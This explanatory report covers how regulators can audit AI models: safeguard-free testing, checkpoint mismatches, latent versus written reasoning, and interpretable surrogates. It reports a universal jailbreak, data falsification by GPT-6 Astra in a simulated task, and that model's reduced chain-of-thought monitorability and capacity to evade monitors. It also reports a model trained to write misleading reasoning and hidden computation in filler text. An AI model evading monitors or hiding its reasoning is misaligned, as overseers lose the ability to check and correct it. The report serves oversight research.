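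In December, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's caveats that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, from TRT Haber, adds OpenAI's reply that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests.

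OpenAI's reply and AISI's result are compatible. AISI measured what the model can do with nothing blocking it, while OpenAI described the barriers to customers using that ability. AISI also regards its result as a minimum, and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes its view that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it has reported. Better tools, a larger budget or a human partner might improve the result.

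Developers remove safeguards for some of their own tests too. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful, without the classifiers it uses in production. The system card states that these tests cover one layer of protection. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes its full protections as refusals the model learns in training, classifiers around the model, and offline detection of abusive accounts. A short audit would probably miss the offline detection, because it examines how people use the service over time.

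### Refusals inside the weights

Switching off a classifier doesn't remove the refusals the model learned in training, because they are part of the weights. These refusals can make a capable model look weak on a test of dangerous knowledge. On 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how for creating biological threats, Astra scored 63.33%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%.

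The adjusted score is an upper limit because the model might have failed some of the questions it didn't attempt. A helpful-only model gives a more direct measurement because it attempts every question, but its weights differ from those of the public model. Safety training could have weakened some skills as well as hiding them, and later training in one version may have added others.

A developer that offers "the model without safeguards" could mean either the production weights with the filters off, which will still refuse some requests, or a sibling model that refuses almost nothing.

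### When the evaluator tests an earlier checkpoint

To finish before a release, evaluators often have to test a checkpoint from before the end of training, and later training changes the weights. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an earlier checkpoint of Anthropic's Claude Mythos completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer one in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. But in 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

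METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents work on their own, faced the same problem in early 2025. OpenAI gave it an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for preliminary tests before the release. METR's results were in line with the figures OpenAI had shared, which gives some reassurance about the checkpoint, but the tests did not measure the released model.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received what the Astra system card calls a "near-final, representative version". Apollo had three days, with fast access and visible reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because testing had been short and Astra's reasoning often showed that it suspected a test. Both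 problems would have remained even if Apollo had tested the exact release.

Safeguards can also change between the test and the release. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method that got past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but The Decoder reports that a configuration issue prevented AISI from checking the final version, so AISI could not say whether the jailbreak still worked on the public system.

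The best-known mismatch between a tested model and the released one involved a leaderboard rather than a safety test. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score of 1417 on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer from two anonymous models. The score ranked second, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version it released. When LMArena added the released version a few days later, it came 32nd. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena said the company should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

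LMArena measures which answers people like, so a fall of 30 places doesn't mean that the released model was much worse at everything. But it does show that two models with the same product name can behave quite differently. Outsiders could discover the mismatch because Meta had published the released model's weights, so anyone could run it and compare the answers. With a closed model, they would have had to rely on the company to enter the right version or admit that it hadn't.

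### Which findings carry over

An auditor who gets working attack code from the production weights with the filters off has shown that the weights in the deployed version can produce it. This finding matters most if someone steals the weights or gets past the filters. It doesn't show that an ordinary customer could get the same code.

A failed attempt in the audit is weaker evidence about the deployed version than a successful one. The deployed version may have tools, documents or more computing time that the auditor's copy lacked, and any of these could turn the failure into a success. A test without safeguards is therefore the worst case only with respect to the parts the auditor removed. Similarly, a search of the activations covers only the prompts the auditor used. If the public system adds a customer's profile to every prompt, the network will process information that was missing from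 the audit.

Refusal rates depend on the whole system. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 harmful requests to the weights alone, and the model refuses 900. If a filter in the public system blocks 80 of the remaining 100 answers, the public gets 20. The auditor's harmful-answer rate of 10% and the public rate of 2% are both correct, but for different systems. The auditor can't calculate the public rate from the filter's general success rate, because the requests that get past the model may also be the ones that get past the filter. Brundage and colleagues call judging a whole system by one of its parts an "abstraction error", and warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes.

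To estimate how often a behaviour occurs in actual use, testers have to rebuild as much of the deployed system as they can. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation, and had Astra produce the next turn with the production software and system prompt. Another model simulated the tool responses. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a third model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; guessing would give 50%. The simulation was therefore fairly realistic, but it covered only one product and one company's employees.

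An outside evaluator would need access to the production settings and records to check such a simulation, which requires a closer relationship with the company than a few weeks of queries. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its pledge. Evaluators working inside a company could send the same requests to the audit version and the public service on the same day, then look through the settings for the cause of any difference. They could also repeat the comparison after each update if the company lets them stay after the release.

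## Readable reasoning as a mode that can be switched on

Some developers could deploy one set of weights and offer auditors a mode in which the model's reasoning is readable. Suppose someone asks a language model how long Carmen spent on puzzles if she solved three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. Most current reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, perhaps "10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70". Each step becomes input for the next, so the text is part of the calculation as well as a record of it.

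Latent reasoning is meant to save time and money by replacing the written steps with hidden states, which are lists of numbers taken from the model's activations. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two such designs, Coconut and CODI. Both feed the final layer's activations back in as the next input without turning them into a word. After six of these steps, the model returns to ordinary text and writes "70", so the user gets the answer sooner but has no working to read.

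### Adding a decoder for auditors

*Beyond Words* (Orlicki, 2025) proposes a model that reasons in a hidden memory and has an optional decoder to write out the reasoning. At step t, the model compresses its hidden state h_t into a summary s_t and stores it in one of the memory's N slots. To retrieve information, it turns h_t into a query, compares the query with every slot, and gives each slot i a weight α_i, with the weights adding up to 1. It retrieves the weighted sum r_t = Σ α_i M[i], where M[i] is the content of slot i, and combines r_t with its hidden state before continuing. In the puzzle, two slots might hold something equivalent to 30 and 40, and the last step would draw mostly on those two.

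The decoder would work as follows:

1. A learned projection converts r_t, or the updated hidden state, into a form that the decoder can read.
2. A small language model writes text from the result.
3. During training, the decoder earns a better score when its text matches example reasoning.
4. The operator switches the decoder on only for an evaluation, or when someone asks for an explanation.

Orlicki built and tested only the memory. In small models trained on Shakespeare, it cut the final training loss, a measure of prediction error, by 35% to 57%. That figure covers only text the models had trained on, so it doesn't show that they predict new text or reason any better. The proposed training could also mislead auditors, because a decoder that learns to match example explanations could write a plausible solution to the puzzle even if the memory held something else.

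*Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents PLaT, a system with a planner that produces a chain of hidden states and a decoder that turns each one into a short piece of text. The text never goes back to the planner, so reading it can't disturb the reasoning. In the main version, the decoder isn't given the question, so if it outputs "5 × 8 = 40", the information must have come from the hidden state.

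However, the decoder can produce several different texts from one hidden state. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten readouts at each position for 1,319 school maths questions, they got an average of 4.6 distinct readouts, 4.3 of them compatible with a reference solution. An auditor who read one of these would not know whether it described the step the planner relied on. Wang and colleagues write that the decoder's usefulness for auditing "remains unverified", because fluent text can be wrong or misdescribe the computation.

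PLaT is also less accurate than written reasoning. On a single attempt, a one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 36.2% of the questions correctly with PLaT and 50.0% when trained to write out its reasoning. In a speed test with the smaller GPT-2, PLaT took about a third less time per question than written reasoning.

### Translating the reasoning or changing it

A decoder like PLaT's translates a model's hidden states without affecting them. The model computes hidden states z from the question x and bases its answer y on them, so the answer's probability is p(y | x, z) whether or not anyone reads the translation. In a text mode, the model instead writes a chain of thought c and bases its answer on that, so the probability becomes p(y | x, c). The auditor reads the same text on which the model bases its answer, but the version that serves the public uses a different computation.

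Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could use the same weights to answer immediately, reason in hidden states (latent mode) or reason in text. On school arithmetic, a Llama model trained with Coconut scored 29.3 percentage points higher in text mode than in latent mode, so the two modes must have given different answers to at least 29.3% of the questions. If the deployed model ran in latent mode, an auditor who saw only text mode would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

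The gap was only 3.5 points for a GPT-2 model trained with CODI. On one logic test, both GPT-2 models did worse in text mode, by 6.0 and 7.4 points. A regulator therefore can't assume the readable mode is more capable, or apply a correction measured on one task to another.

### Finding steps in the hidden states

An auditor may be able to read hidden states without a trained decoder. The logit lens, an older interpretability method, lists the vocabulary entries that a hidden state most resembles. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied it to a Coconut model solving the crossword puzzle, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 each topped a list, in that order. Across four models, they found a complete reference solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered questions when they also allowed numbers from the question as starting values. They found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, so chance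 doesn't explain the result.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe also changed numbers in the question to see whether the hidden steps changed to match. For example, changing the time per crossword to 20 minutes should change the decoded 30 to 60. For the model that did best on this test, every step passed all three such checks in 67% of correct answers. They still call their evidence correlational, because a number can appear in the hidden states without contributing to the answer.

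On two logic datasets, the latent models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers skipped the hidden steps, while models that reasoned in text needed between 47% and 98% of their steps.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) tests whether such readable patterns reveal how latent models reason. It compares Coconut and CODI with control models that lack a supposedly essential part of the design. One control uses learned placeholders instead of feeding hidden states back in, yet its states matched the intermediate results of a reference solution more often than CODI's did. Finding those results in a model is therefore poor evidence that it reasons as its designers intended.

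Aswal and colleagues also removed the hidden steps and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Arithmetic, with steps | Arithmetic, steps removed | Graph task, with steps | Graph task, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Coconut, altered training order | 30.8% | 39.1% | 96.0% | 91.8% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Coconut relied heavily on its hidden steps for arithmetic but hardly at all for the graph task, while the variant with an altered training order did better at arithmetic without them. But a step that a model can do without may still affect its answers. On the graph task, removing certain components of Coconut's hidden states left its accuracy intact, but strongly amplifying them changed its answers.

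These findings are compatible with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's. Changing the question tests whether the decoded steps depend on the input, while changing the hidden states tests whether the answer depends on those steps. An auditor needs both results to treat a readout as an explanation. Both teams worked with models of about a billion parameters or fewer. The latent models had also learned from written solutions, which may have made their hidden steps easier to read than those of a model that developed latent reasoning another way.

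### Forcing hidden states through words

A developer can also restrict the hidden states to information that people can read, then check whether the model still works. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), Engels, McDougall and colleagues did this with a Google DeepMind model that drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it repeatedly. Between revisions, DiffusionGemma passes on its current draft and a set of vectors that people can't read directly.

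Engels and colleagues measured DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of calculation with no readable step. If the vectors count as unreadable, its depth is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4, the corresponding model that writes one word at a time. If they count as readable, the ratio is 1.1. The 28.6 figure assumes 48 rounds of revision, though the model usually needs 12 to 16.

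To find out which figure was fairer, the researchers limited the vectors to words that the model gave a probability above 3%. Scores on maths, science and coding benchmarks didn't fall. Even in the earliest rounds, more than 85% of the remaining words were guesses at the final text near that position or words similar to it. This test gives stronger evidence than a readout alone, because the restricted model had to work without the discarded information. A developer could also deploy the restricted model, so that the auditor would inspect the same computation the public used.

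The finished text can still omit a step. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence but replace a final digit 3 with the word "Gold". In some runs, the model wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it. An auditor would need the intermediate drafts to see that step.

DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on a set of monitoring tests that used only the finished reasoning and answer. However, its responses in these tests ran over many blocks, which it writes in order, so much of the reasoning passed through ordinary text. Engels and colleagues warn that their results depend on this model's design and training and may not hold for future latent models.

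### Checking for a known problem

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability requires only that an observer can detect some specified behaviour from the available evidence, even if the reasoning is incomplete or inaccurate.

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared how well text and latent reasoning can be monitored in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They asked each question with and without a hint in which the user suggests the correct answer, and counted a run as relying on the hint if the hint made the model switch to that answer. They also trained the models further to use hints, so that every type of model produced enough cases to detect.

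The monitors received only the runs with a hint. Ferreira and colleagues scored the monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a random run that relied on the hint as more suspicious than a random run that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

A classifier that read the activations at the answer did best for most tasks and types of reasoning. In maths, monitors that read the written reasoning could match it because the model often obviously contradicted itself when it relied on the hint. Its answer conflicted with its last written calculation in 79% of runs where it relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On common-sense questions, the figures were 26% and 7%, because the model could write plausible support for whichever answer the user had suggested.

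In maths, monitoring latent reasoning through logit-lens text worked as well as monitoring written reasoning. A decoder trained to translate the hidden states didn't improve monitoring. On common-sense questions, it produced the same uninformative phrase, beginning with "People", for every hidden state.

The activation classifiers performed worse on an unfamiliar set of common-sense questions. The AUROC of the classifier for the latent model with the trained decoder fell by 0.25 to 0.53, little better than guessing, while the AUROC for the text-reasoning model's classifier fell by 0.05 to 0.76. An auditor who knows what to look for and has labelled examples may therefore learn more from activations than from a translation, but should recheck the classifier on new kinds of input. A classifier for hint reliance would also not reveal a problem that nobody had thought to label.

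### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Even a model that writes out its reasoning can do some of it outside the written text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 large models answering without a chain of thought, with or without filler before the answer, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about the problem.

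Filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the multi-step arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its answers themselves, which may have distorted the result. Several other models did not improve with filler.

In another test, a hidden instruction told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. With filler, it followed the instruction in 44.5% of the relevant cases, up from 33.5% without filler, and multiplied just as accurately. Nothing in the text showed that it had checked whether the product was odd. Filler produced no significant gain in two harder conditions.

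These tasks are artificial, and filler helped much less than written reasoning does. In one setting, filler helped the open model Qwen3-235B even when the researchers blocked the filler positions from using the question, so some of the benefit may not come from hidden calculation about the problem. The results show that large models can do useful work that leaves no trace in the text, but they don't show that models hide misconduct this way in practice.

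Training can also make the visible text misleading. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly while writing reasoning that would lead another model to the wrong answer. It learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait", and then argue for a wrong conclusion that it ignored in its final answer.

OpenAI reported a related problem in GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release. In September 2026, The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability from previous models. According to a passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, this means Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI tested Astra both in normal conditions and with an incentive to evade the monitor.

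*Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that models of this class could evade OpenAI's monitors under adversarial conditions. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. A regulator would therefore learn less from reading Astra's chain of thought, though the model may misbehave less often.

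Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs some layers repeatedly before producing each word, allowing more calculation between words. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until their models' reasoning was unreadable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

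### Summaries for users and originals for auditors

A developer whose model reasons in text can show users a summary and give auditors the original reasoning, as even Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level requires. This avoids the problem of comparing two modes. If the system writes the summary after the model has finished reasoning, the summary can't affect the answer, and the auditor can read the reasoning the deployed model used.

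Suppose the lender's model writes 2,000 words about an applicant, including one sentence that treats her postcode as a sign of risk, and the summary mentions only her income and debt. Everything in the summary may be accurate, but it leaves out the sentence that matters most to a regulator. The auditor needs both texts to find the omission, ideally for a random sample of real applications that the developer didn't choose.

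The original is better evidence than the summary, but it can still be unfaithful. If the model weighed the postcode without writing about it, the auditor would find no mention of it in either text.

### Comparing the two modes

Suppose the lender's model uses latent reasoning for applicants and written reasoning for the regulator. The regulator could run the same 1,000 past applications through each mode twice, with identical system prompts and other settings. If two runs of the same mode differ on about 20 applications, but runs of different modes differ on 100, switching modes changes some decisions. Comparing approval rates wouldn't be enough, because both modes could approve 700 people but not the same 700. How large a difference the regulator should tolerate is a statistical question that arises with any two versions of a model.

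Even if the decisions matched, the written reasoning might have had no effect on them. To test this, the regulator could change one step and let the model continue from there. In the crossword puzzle, changing "10 × 3 = 30" to "10 × 3 = 50" should change the answer from 70 to 90 if the model relies on what it wrote. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have noticed the error and corrected it. The regulator would need to try many edits, including plausible ones such as a different debt ratio for a loan applicant.

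In latent mode, the equivalent test is to remove the hidden states or replace them with those from another application. If the decision changes to fit the other application, the hidden states influence it. Any readout of those states should change in the same way, and the regulator should also try the readout method on a control model to see whether it finds convincing steps there too. The regulator could also change one fact in the application, such as the postcode, and check whether both modes respond alike. If only the latent mode then refuses the applicant, the written reasoning leaves out something that affects real decisions.

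Editing a model's written reasoning requires much less access than replacing its hidden states, which takes white-box or "de facto" white-box access. A regulator would only need permission to insert text into the model's unfinished response. Baherwani and colleagues found that the public interfaces for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 didn't allow this, so a regulator would have to request this permission along with the readable mode.

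## Training a separate interpretable model to stand in for the deployed one

A developer can leave the deployed model unchanged and train a surrogate for the regulator to study. The hypothetical lender's surrogate could be a short decision tree, but a language model does too much for a tree to imitate. Researchers have instead built surrogates that are neural networks, or that replace some of the original's layers, with constraints that make the calculation easier to follow. These constraints usually make the surrogate less capable, less faithful to the original, or more expensive.

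### Why dense networks are hard to read

Ordinary language models are dense, meaning that nearly all of their weights are nonzero, so each neuron connects to a great many others. Tracing one decision through a dense network requires adding up an enormous number of small contributions, and the neurons rarely correspond to single concepts. One hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

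Suppose a network has only two neurons to record three facts about a loan applicant: high debt, late payments and a recent move. It could use the activations (1, 0) for high debt, (−0.5, 0.87) for late payments and (−0.5, −0.87) for a recent move. To check for a fact, a later layer multiplies each neuron's activation by the matching number in that fact's pair and adds the two results. An applicant with high debt alone scores 1 for high debt and −0.5 for each of the other two facts, and the network can ignore negative scores.

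This works well as long as the facts rarely occur together. An applicant with both high debt and late payments scores only 0.5 on each. Mixing concepts also makes the neurons hard to interpret. An auditor who sees −0.5 on the first neuron can't tell whether the applicant paid late or recently moved, and a real network mixes far more than three concepts.

### Forcing most weights to zero

If superposition is the problem, a network with more neurons and fewer connections should be easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained such networks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). Their models are small Transformers, the design behind most language models, trained only on Python code. A Transformer alternates attention layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information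 at each word.

The procedure starts with a dense network. After every training step, it keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is left. The models also set about three in four activations to zero.

When most of a network's weights are zero, each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the individual numbers that pass from layer to layer. This discourages the network from spreading one concept over many channels. For a model of fixed size, allowing fewer nonzero weights made the calculation easier to follow but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both.

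To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks. Each asks the model to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For instance, a model has to decide whether a string ends with a single or a double quotation mark, whether a variable holds a set or a string, or whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest group of connected neurons and channels that could do the task without help from the rest of the network:

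1. They attached an on-off switch to every neuron and channel.
2. When a switch was off, they held that neuron or channel at its average activation, so that it carried no information about the current input.
3. They trained the switches to do the task well while leaving as few as possible on.
4. They kept the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, normally 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86%.

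At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit, performance on the task got much worse, so the circuit was necessary for the task as well as sufficient.

### How a sparse model closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and 9 connections. Suppose the code contains an opening bracket followed by a double quotation mark, then some text. An early MLP layer calculates two numbers at the quotation mark. One detects quotation marks and is positive for either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

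When the string is about to end, an attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the opening mark. The head copies the other number to the current position, and the model closes the string with a double mark if that number is positive. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues hope that, with so few connections, people could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

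They also traced how a model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. It can therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets among ten words and symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among forty give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among ten.

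The sparse model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Studying the sparse model therefore revealed a fault in dense models, even though nobody had trained it to imitate them. The shared fault doesn't prove that the models share a mechanism, but it is a reason to look for one.

Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose them because they looked simple. On harder tasks, some nodes still served several purposes. The circuits also fell short on a stricter test called causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values from other inputs, instead of a fixed average, and the model's performance should not drop.

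### Measures of fidelity

The string-closing circuit explains a model that no one deploys. To use it as evidence about another model, an auditor would need to know how closely the two match. Researchers use several measures:

- Added loss compares how well the two models predict text. A model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Added loss is the surrogate's loss minus the original's.
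- Divergence compares all the probabilities, whichever word came next. If the original gives word w the probability P(w) and the surrogate gives it Q(w), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)). It is zero only if the probabilities are identical.
- Top-choice agreement is the share of cases in which both models consider the same word most probable.
- Agreement under intervention compares how the models respond when researchers make corresponding changes inside them.

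These measures can rank surrogates differently. Take the shopkeeper's chatbot, which gives accounting packages A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and suppose that the text it is predicting actually continues with B:

| Model | A | B | C | Top choice | Divergence from the original | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A | 0 | 1.20 |
| Cautious surrogate | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 | B | 0.05 | 0.80 |
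| Overconfident surrogate | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A | 0.52 | 3.00 |

The cautious surrogate has a small divergence from the original and a lower loss, but it recommends a different package. The overconfident surrogate recommends the same package as the original, but its probabilities are much further from the original's. Neither result shows whether a surrogate reaches its answer in the same way as the original, so researchers also intervene inside the models.

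When a surrogate replaces individual layers, researchers can also report its reconstruction error, which is the difference between its output for a layer and the original layer's output, usually scaled by the size of the original output. A small reconstruction error can still matter if it changes the values that determine the model's answer.

### Building bridges between a dense and a sparse model

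A sparse model trained by itself might close strings correctly but use a different method from the dense model. Gao and colleagues therefore trained sparse models to match an existing dense model layer by layer. They connected the two with "bridges", one before each attention layer and one before each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back.

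Let d_i be the dense model's activations at position i in the sequence of layers, and s_i the sparse model's. The encoder f_i should turn d_i into s_i, and the decoder g_i should turn s_i into d_i. Training works as follows:

1. Both models process the same text, and the procedure records their activations at every bridge.
2. A reconstruction loss penalises inaccurate conversions in either direction. It is the sum over all positions of NMSE(f_i(d_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), d_i), where NMSE is the mean squared error scaled by the size of the target.
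3. In a hybrid pass, the dense model processes the text up to position i, the encoder converts its activations, and the sparse model finishes the calculation. The training penalises the KL divergence between the resulting word probabilities and those of the dense model.
4. Another hybrid pass starts in the sparse model, uses the decoder, and finishes in the dense model, with the same penalty.
5. The procedure adjusts the sparse model and the bridges to reduce all these losses, together with the sparse model's ordinary loss at predicting code.

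Hybrid passes can catch errors that the reconstruction loss misses. For example, an encoder could reproduce nearly all of the activations but lose the one number that separates single from double quotation marks. The reconstruction loss might barely change, but the sparse model would then end the string with the wrong mark, and the divergence would rise.

Ideally, the training would cover every mixture of dense and sparse layers. A model with four attention layers and four MLPs has 2⁸, or 256, such mixtures, and the number doubles with each added layer. Gao and colleagues used only the mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

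The researchers tested bridges with a four-layer dense model. They found the circuit for closing strings in a bridged sparse model, which resembled the one described above, and chose the channel that records the type of quotation mark. They gave both models a string that began with a double mark and calculated how the channel's value would differ if the mark had been single. The bridge translated that difference into a change to the dense model's activations. Applying the change steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark.

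In the other test, the code ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line, whereas "while True" requires a colon in Python. Changing the relevant channel in another sparse model and passing the change through the bridge made the dense model more likely to write a colon, though the effect was weaker.

These tests are stronger evidence than matching outputs, because a change the researchers understood in one model had the predicted effect in the other. But they involve only two features in one tiny dense model, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also don't show how much of the dense model's behaviour the sparse model captures.

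### What sparse models cost

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Modern AI chips are fast because they move and multiply solid blocks of numbers. When nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, the chip must either process the zeros too or fetch each weight separately. Gao and colleagues argue that even purpose-built chips could not fully close the gap.

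Running costs matter less for a surrogate that only auditors use, but the training cost remains. Gao and colleagues also conclude that their method can't fully interpret the most advanced models, and they had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In larger models, the circuits for complicated behaviour might be too big for people to study unaided, and some behaviour may have no simple description at all.

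Researchers have suggested two ways forward. One is to build sparse models up to about the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and look for patterns that recur in larger dense models. The other is to bridge a sparse model to an advanced one only for a narrow and important set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals. A narrow surrogate could be enough for a regulator with a specific question, but it would not show how the deployed model handles inputs outside the chosen set.

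### Replacing layers with transcoders

Researchers can replace only the parts of a model that are hardest to read, instead of training a whole second network. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. It learns to produce the same output from the same input, using a large number of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Its output is a sum Σ z_h d_h, where z_h is the strength of feature h and d_h is what that feature contributes. If people can recognise what activates each feature, they can use the features to describe what the layer does.

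In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built "replacement models" with cross-layer transcoders. Each transcoder feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the original MLPs' output, plus a penalty for using many features. The researchers used up to 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

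One example is how Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers and make answers in the right range more likely. Others respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and make answers ending in 5 more likely. Later features combine these results to produce 95. The replacement model represents this addition as a combination of rough rules, rather than the column method taught in schools.

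The largest replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original in 50% of tests. To leave out easy cases, the researchers tested only words that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. For the 18-layer model, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, with about 88 active features per word. For Haiku, the figures were about 21.7% and 235.

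### What the error terms do

Small errors in early layers can grow as later layers build on them. To study a particular prompt more exactly, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" for it. At every word and layer, they add an error term equal to what the transcoder failed to reproduce. If an MLP's output was 2.0 and the features account for 1.7, the error term is 0.3. They also hold fixed the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, and the factors it uses to rescale activations.

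With the error terms included, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The error terms would make up the difference however poor the transcoder was, so this match doesn't show that the features explain the output. The researchers' diagrams show what an error term affects but not what causes it, so a path traced back to an error term ends there unexplained.

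A developer who gave a regulator such a model would therefore need to disclose how much of the result depends on error terms. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The completeness score gives partial credit when features supply some of the important inputs at each step, while the replacement score is higher when explanations run all the way from the prompt to the output. For one prompt, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 with an ordinary transcoder for each layer.

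The researchers also tested the local replacement model by making corresponding changes in it and the original, then comparing the effects one layer later. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, and the replacement model became especially unreliable about the size of the effects. In a separate test, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect the researchers observed when they removed the earlier feature.

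Cross-layer features can also make the explanation simpler than the model. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with one transcoder per layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged these repeated steps into features in the first layer, so the interaction no longer appeared. If the original model does rely on that interaction, the cross-layer explanation is easier to read but wrong about how the model arrives at Denmark.

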